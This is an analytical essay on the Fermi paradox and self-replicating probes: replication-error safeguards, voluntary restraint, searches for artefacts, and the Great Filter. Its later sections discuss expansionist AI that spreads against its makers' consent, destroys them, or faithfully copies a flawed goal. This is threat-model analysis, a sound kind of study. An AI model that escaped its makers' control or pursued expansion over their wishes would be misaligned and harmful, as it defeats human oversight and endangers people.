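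Alternatively, the makers might not mind losing control. Tipler wrote that a von Neumann machine with human-level intelligence would be a person made of metal, and that a civilization that had outgrown racism would regard such machines as its heirs, with the same right to freedom. A species that was still racist would fear biological aliens too, and might launch probes to claim the galaxy before the aliens did. These arguments don't make the probes less dangerous to inhabited planets, but they do show that a species could understand the danger and launch anyway.

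Wiley defended Tipler by comparing probe replication to cell division in the human body. Exploring the galaxy takes about 10^11 copies, one for each star. A human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. He inferred that the risk of a cancerous probe anywhere in the galaxy is about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, attributes around 30% of deaths in developed countries to cancer. On Wiley's reasoning, the chance of a runaway would then be about three in a million.

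This assumes that copying a probe goes wrong no more often than cell division does. Wiley thought engineers should do at least as well as evolution, which works without foresight. They might, but cells have had billions of years of testing, and nobody has yet copied a probe. The comparison does provide a target. To keep the chance of any runaway in 10^11 copies below 1%, the chance per copy has to be below 10^-13.

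The comparison also leaves out accumulated errors. Cancer usually takes several mutations in the same line of cells, each removing another restraint on growth, so the length of the line matters as well as the total number of copies. Ordinary human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions, whereas a line of probes needs 20,000 generations to cross the galaxy, 400 times as many. Suppose a runaway requires k separate faults, each with a small chance u of appearing in each copy, and nothing repairs them. The chance that a line of g generations accumulates them all is then about (gu)^k. With two faults, making the line 400 times longer raises the chance by a factor of 160,000, which more than cancels Wiley's 100,000. With three faults, the factor is 64 million.

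Errors build up in this way only if each probe passes on its own mistakes. Wiley's suggestion of a checksum, a short number calculated from the stored plans, would largely prevent that. If the plans change, the number almost always changes too, and the probe can reject the copy. A random change gets past a 128-bit checksum about once in 3 × 10^38 cases. In 2015 Axel Kowald argued that accumulating mutations would eventually stop probes from working, and Ellery gave a similar answer, proposing error-correcting codes. These methods are a much better reply to Sagan and Newman than the comparison with cancer.

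But they protect only against damage to the plans. If the original design contains a mistake, every copy will reproduce it. A probe with human-level intelligence might also decide to change its own rules. Ellery would prevent this by putting its control system in read-only memory, so that the probe could not learn. Yet he also writes that a probe must adapt to unfamiliar star systems, which implies learning, and that its makers could send it improved designs by radio. Engineers might fix the rules on copying and leave the rest open, but a machine that can build any device could build another machine without those rules.

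Wiley responded that we should imagine the probe as at least as intelligent as a human. He argued that if we cannot picture a group of brilliant and wise people multiplying like a cancer, we should not expect probes to do so either. An intelligent probe might well notice that one of its offspring was defective. But this argument depends mostly on the probes being wise, since a machine could be brilliant and still have aims that its makers would hate.

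Ellery has also looked for ways to limit the number of copies. In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Ellery and Eiben (2019) proposed kill switches for machines on the Moon that would depend on materials people could withhold. That would not work for a probe light-years away. For probes, Ellery suggested a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on DNA that shorten with each cell division until the cell can no longer divide.

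If such a counter runs down along the whole line of descent, as telomeres do, it has to allow 20,000 generations for the probes to cross the galaxy in short steps, but 117 doublings are enough to use up all the stars. If each new probe starts with a fresh count, even a limit of two copies each allows endless doubling. The limit would have to apply to each star system, so that a probe stopped copying when it found enough others there. Ellery himself found that cancers defeat the counters in cells. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial on the debate, calls for multiple layers of protection that nobody has yet explored.

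Sagan and Newman's fear was reasonable, and a cautious civilization might well decide against building the machines. But their explanation of the missing probes works only if every civilization makes the same decision.

### One exception is enough

Hart made the same demand of every explanation based on motives. The astronomer and science fiction writer David Brin called a similar idea, that alien species will not all behave alike, the principle of non-exclusiveness. If M civilizations decide independently, and each has a probability q of ever launching probes, the chance that none does is (1 − q)^M. For a thousand civilizations and a q of 1%, that chance is about 0.00004.

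A small q is hard to maintain over a long history. Suppose that in any given century a civilization has a 1 in 100,000 chance of launching, either because its government decides to or because some group ignores the ban. Over a million years, or 10,000 centuries, the chance adds up to almost 10%. The long-lived civilizations that SETI most hopes to find also have the most time to change their minds.

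The formula stops working if the decisions have a common cause. The danger of self-copying machines might be so clear that anyone able to build them also sees why they must not. Say there is a 10% chance that this is true and that it stops everybody, and a 90% chance that the thousand civilizations decide independently as before. The probability of finding no probes is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.1

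which is more than 2,000 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that everyone reasons alike. This is the best way to defend voluntary restraint, and it doesn't require aliens to resemble each other in anything except their ability to recognize a fatal mistake.

The evidence from Earth does not favor Sagan and Newman's argument. Wiley and Ellery both considered and rejected it. Ellery thinks self-copying machines are too useful for anyone to give up, and his group is trying to build one. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that humans built nuclear weapons in enormous numbers, although these also threatened their makers. Rivalry drove that arms race, and a probe that reports back in 10,000 years would be of little use as a weapon, but self-copying factories at home could give one country a large advantage over another. It would not help the argument if careless civilizations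 were killed by their own machines, because any machines able to travel would outlive their makers and spread.

Policing would also mean that civilizations' decisions were no longer independent. A civilization that fears these machines has a reason to stop others from building them, since even if it builds none, another civilization's probes could consume its planets. If the first civilization in the galaxy succeeded in stopping all others, only its own decision would matter. With q at 1%, the chance of finding no probes would then be 99%, however many civilizations came later.

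But it would have to act quickly. News of a launch on the far side of the galaxy would take up to 100,000 years to arrive. By then Tipler's fast probes would have spread 2,500 light-years and reached tens of millions of stars, and the police would still have to get there. They would need outposts in advance, and it would take a few million to have one within 100 light-years of every star. The easiest way to build so many is with machines that copy themselves, so the police would have to launch von Neumann probes of their own.

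## What missing probes show about civilizations and about expanding AI

A police force with an outpost near every star would have one near the Sun, which would contradict Tipler's fifth premise, that no probe is in the solar system. Any other account in which the probes are here but we haven't noticed them would contradict it too.

### Whether the solar system is empty

Tipler expected a probe built to make contact to announce itself with something like an orbiting Coca-Cola sign. He put the chance that the first probe had arrived within the past 20 years, too recently for anyone to notice, at about one in a billion, which is 20 years divided by the age of the galaxy.

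The remaining possibility is that the probes are hiding. The zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, holds that extraterrestrials know about us and choose to stay out of sight. Tipler replied that they would probably have arrived when the Earth had only single-celled life, so they would have had no reason to conceal their technology, and the whole asteroid belt would now be full of their debris. He considered the absence of this debris the best evidence that they do not exist. But nobody had searched the belt for it. Tipler suggested looking there for the waste heat of construction, and was amused that the belt does give off infrared radiation.

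Tipler conceded that very advanced beings could be here and remain undetectable if they wished, though he thought believing in them was much like believing that UFOs are alien spacecraft. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he called it an undeniable fact that "they aren't here", then explained that he meant they are not obviously present. That is hard to dispute, but his argument requires that they not be here at all.

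Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, objected that hardly anyone had looked for probes. He assumed a probe 1 to 10 metres across, which the telescopes of the time would have missed beyond 0.01 to 1 astronomical unit (the distance from the Earth to the Sun), depending on its size and brightness. Even a sphere with a radius of one astronomical unit fills less than 0.002% of the volume inside Pluto's orbit.

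Freitas also calculated that 99.96% of the solar system's surface area was unexamined at this level of detail, which is an exaggeration because his total of 1.3 × 10^11 square kilometres must include the cloud tops of the four giant planets. These make up over nine tenths of the total. The solid surfaces of the planets and larger moons cover about 1.6 × 10^9 square kilometres. By his count, people had surveyed 5 × 10^7 square kilometres, or 3% of that solid surface, nearly all on Earth.

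If a hundred artefacts had been lying in plain view at random places on those surfaces, a survey of 3% would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. If there had been only one artefact, the survey would almost certainly have missed it. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has since photographed the Moon at a resolution of half a metre, and in 2025 Ellery judged that maps of the Earth and Moon were good enough to exclude artefacts on the surface. The Moon and the Earth's land make up about a ninth of the solid area, so if there were 25 artefacts, the chance that at least one was there would be about 95%. A single quiet probe could still be almost anywhere, but the solar system is unlikely to contain a lot of machinery unless it is in the asteroid belt, where Freitas thought even large habitats would look like natural objects.

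Freitas had a second objection, that the inference is invalid whatever the searches find. If extraterrestrials exist, they are probably here; if they are here, we would probably observe them; we do not; so they do not exist. The word "probably" breaks the chain, because something can be probable and still not happen. This is correct as a point about deductive proof. He added that probability theory could not repair the argument, since we have no statistics on extraterrestrials, but here he went too far. Let b be the chance that a probe is here if other civilizations exist, and c the chance that we would have noticed it. Seeing nothing then has a probability of 1 − bc if they exist and 1 if they do not, so

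new odds that they exist = old odds × (1 − bc)

This holds whatever the old odds were. If b is 1, the odds fall by 90% when c is 90% and by only 3% when c is 3%. Tipler's argument is therefore legitimate, but its strength depends on c, and the poor state of the searches weakens it much more than any flaw in its logic.

### What a careful probe would leave behind

Tipler's prediction that probes would leave the asteroid belt full of debris assumes that they would be wasteful. Ellery argues that engineers would design a self-replicating machine to waste as little as possible. It could extract iron, nickel and cobalt with carbon monoxide, which would escape into space, and it would repair its old equipment or build it into its offspring. The most likely leftovers are clays, and heated clays have much the same infrared spectrum as the dark, carbon-rich asteroids. Mining scars would also be hard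 to recognize, because many asteroids are already loose piles of rubble. Porcelain, which the machine might use as electrical insulation, would be much harder to mistake for something natural.

Fuel collection would be no easier to trace. By Ellery's figures, a starship that fueled at Jupiter, taking enough helium-3 to brake at its destination, would remove about one part in 10^12 of the helium-3 in Jupiter's upper atmosphere.

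He expects better evidence on the Moon, where gravity makes factory work easier and the rock contains thorium for nuclear reactors. A thorium reactor produces neodymium and barium as waste, so it would leave unusual ratios of thorium to these elements. A uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon acted as a natural reactor 1.8 billion years ago, and scientists recognized it because the ore contained too little of the isotope that reactors consume.

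The lunar signal could be very faint, though. Ellery imagines 1.5 million factories, built within six and a half years, which together burn almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year. The Moon's crust holds about 10^13 tonnes, so a thousand years at that rate would use less than a millionth of it. An instrument would probably have to land near a reactor or its waste to detect anything.

Old machinery would not stay visible either. Small impacts bury or destroy objects on the lunar surface in about 40 to 80 million years on average, so photographs that show no artifacts are little evidence about the first 98% of the Moon's history. Researchers have tested software that searches the orbiter's images for odd features, and it detected the Apollo 15 lander. People would have to check the results, because an older image-analysis method classified parts of Mars as possibly artificial.

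Ellery's most speculative idea is that a probe would leave something in exchange for the material it used. If nobody lived here yet, it might bury a gift, most obviously a universal constructor, beside asteroid metal on the Moon, where only a species advanced enough to mine there would find it. He argues that such an exchange rules out the zoo hypothesis, at least under certain conditions, because a probe cannot trade with the residents while hiding from them. But until somebody mines the Moon, we could not distinguish a buried gift from a hidden probe, or from no probe at all. These are all proposals, and he reports no search of his own.

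### AI that outlives its makers

Tipler's probe is itself an AI, and he held that humans had good enough rockets to start exploring the galaxy the next day but lacked human-level computers. AI has since made up much of that lack, and it now matches or beats experts in a good deal of mathematics and programming. In 2025 Ellery still considered language models poorly suited to a probe because they lack experience of sensing and moving in the physical world. No AI yet has a self-copying factory to run, either.

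An AI might also launch the probes for its own purposes. An expansionist AI is one whose goals lead it to spread through space and use the resources it finds, with or without its makers' consent. Tipler's inference applies to it as it does to any other launcher.

The absence of probes bears on the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into a civilization that spreads through space. As *The Great Filter* explains, an early filter stops development before our present stage, and a late filter stops it afterwards. AI looks like a natural candidate for a late filter, since it might destroy every civilization that builds it.

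In 2010 Katja Grace explained the problem with this idea in a post called "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters". An AI that destroys its makers and then expands would fill the sky with its own machines instead of theirs, and we should see those machines or already have fallen victim to them. Hanson made the same point in passing, and his remark prompted "UFAI cannot be the Great Filter", a post on the forum LessWrong (UFAI is short for unfriendly AI). The post adds that anyone confident in a late filter, meaning that most civilizations like ours soon end, should doubt that expansionist AI is what usually ends them. Someone who is instead confident that expansionist AI is the main danger at our stage should conclude that few civilizations ever got this far.

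The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed AI as the Great Filter in 2024. According to Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), the absence of civilizations spanning whole star systems or galaxies suggests that something halts civilizations within a few centuries of their emergence. On this proposal, superintelligent AI arrives before a species has settled other planets, and the species does not survive it.

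AI that destroys its makers can explain an empty sky only if it perishes with them or stays at home. A war fought with AI weapons might leave no working machines on either side. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested that an AI might only stimulate its own reward signal and have no use for other stars. But like voluntary restraint, these outcomes would have to be nearly universal to explain the empty sky.

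Garrett's timing fits Tipler's probe because the probe needs a computer of human-level intelligence, so a civilization becomes able to launch one at roughly the time it becomes able to build an AI that could destroy it. Ellery points out that a filter can't explain the absence of self-replicating probes if it comes after their launch, because the probes keep going without their makers. Garrett's explanation therefore requires the disaster to come before the launch in almost every case, and the two may be only decades apart.

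### Faithful copies of a bad goal

Sagan and Newman feared that probes would mutate as they copied themselves. A short LessWrong post, *[LINK] Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, treats their worry as one about friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humans. Checksums and similar safeguards deal with mutation, but they also preserve any mistake in the original design, including any in the probe's goals.

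If the makers tell a probe to explore as many stars as possible but forget to tell it to spare inhabited planets, every copy will pass the copying check with that omission intact, through all 20,000 generations it takes to cross the galaxy. Less accurate copying would at least give the bad goal a chance to break down on the way. Locking the control program into read-only memory, as Ellery suggested, would preserve the mistake even if somebody noticed it. In 2025 Ellery wrote that a probe needs AI capable enough to run it but constrained enough not to do harm. Accurate copying can preserve such constraints, but only after someone has worked out what they should be.

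### How much silence says about our own AI

The LessWrong post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats the absence of probes as a reason to worry less about AI. If AI often destroyed its makers and then expanded, some of it should be here by now. According to the post, unless we are unique, something must stop civilizations from growing without limit, and although this may be self-destruction, it cannot be AI that goes on consuming resources. The argument does not hold if we are unique, which we may be.

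Let M be the number of civilizations that reached our stage early enough for their machines to have got here, and x the share of them that produce expansionist AI. At the 5% level used earlier for Tipler's estimate, silence tells us only that

M × x ≤ 3

If M is 0, x can be anything up to 100%, and the silence contains no information about what our own AI will do.

We do not know M, so the silence has to count partly against each factor. Suppose we begin by thinking M is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, and x equally likely to be 50% or 0.1%, independently of M. Each of the four combinations has a chance of 25%. Silence is certain in both cases where M is 0. With a thousand civilizations it is practically impossible if x is 50%, and has a probability of about 37% if x is 0.1%. After we observe silence, the chance that x is 50% is

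0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.37) ≈ 42%

The chance that x has the higher value has fallen only from 50% to 42%, while the chance that there were a thousand civilizations has fallen from 50% to 16%. Someone who had been certain that the thousand civilizations existed would now be almost certain that x is 0.1%. The comfort therefore depends on confidence that other civilizations existed, and Tipler denied that they did.

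### Observers where nothing has arrived

The calculation also assumes that we could have been observers in a galaxy that an AI had already consumed. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* objected that people can ask such questions only on worlds that no one has dismantled for resources. Those people will all find their own neighbourhood empty, however common expansion is elsewhere.

Hanson and colleagues built this selection effect into a model in 2021. Their "grabby" civilizations expand, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others from arising there. Many stars will shine for far longer than the universe has existed, which makes it puzzling that we appeared so early. In the model, this is because grabby civilizations will soon have taken the available space, so no new civilization can appear much later.

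The reviewer in Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) drew a conclusion closer to Tipler's. His own modelling had suggested that spreading civilizations must be very rare if they last longer than about 20,000 years, because otherwise one would have visited or colonized Earth by now. That reasoning works for visitors who would have left Earth's life alone, but it is much weaker for visitors who would have dismantled the planet, since we could never have observed their arrival. The absence of probes is therefore better evidence against peaceful explorers than against expansionist AI, provided we would have noticed the explorers.

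Selection does not explain why we see no expansion approaching. Tipler's fast probes advance at a fortieth of the speed of light, so a civilization on the far side of the galaxy could watch the frontier for almost four million years before it arrived. The commenter replied that the expansion might be much faster. At 99.9% of light speed, a frontier that had crossed the whole galaxy would arrive only about 100 years after its own light, and few civilizations would happen to be watching during that century. Others in the discussion doubted that a probe could survive collisions with interstellar matter at such speeds, or slow down when it arrived.

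Another commenter replied that we have appeared too late for this explanation. If intelligent life were common and its machines consumed everything, most civilizations that saw an empty sky would have lived early, before their galaxies filled up. If expansion becomes possible when a galaxy is 5 billion years old and then starts once every billion years on average, the chance that the galaxy is still empty at 10 billion years is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. Our galaxy is at least 10 billion years old, so we would be among the last to find one empty. The objection is weaker if civilizations become more frequent as galaxies age, because then most of them appear late anyway. Even so, our late appearance restores some of the evidence against this scenario that the selection effect removes.

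### Probes from other galaxies

Tipler considered only the Milky Way. In 2013 Armstrong and Sandberg extended the argument to other galaxies. They calculated that a civilization that had surrounded its star with solar collectors could use about six hours of the star's energy output to launch self-replicating probes at every galaxy within reach. They also found that probes from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now.

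This makes the absence of probes much harder to explain as luck. If a million galaxies each had 10^11 star systems old enough to have sent probes here, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a system sends them would fall from 3 × 10^−11 to 3 × 10^−17. The true limit is less strict, since probes from the more distant galaxies would have had to leave billions of years ago, when fewer systems were old enough. It also applies only to civilizations or AIs that would try to leave their own galaxy.

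An expansionist AI could still exist too far away to have reached us. A commenter on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* imagined one that started a billion years ago, 100 million light-years away, and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. It would be arriving about now, but from twice as far away it would need another billion years. Light from its galaxy would have reached us long before, and might show that it had already rebuilt that galaxy. Astronomers have looked for the waste heat of stars enclosed by solar collectors, and for whole galaxies of such stars, and Ellery reports that they have found neither. We could exist whether or not machines filled distant galaxies, so the selection effect does not weaken this evidence as it weakens the evidence from our own empty neighbourhood.
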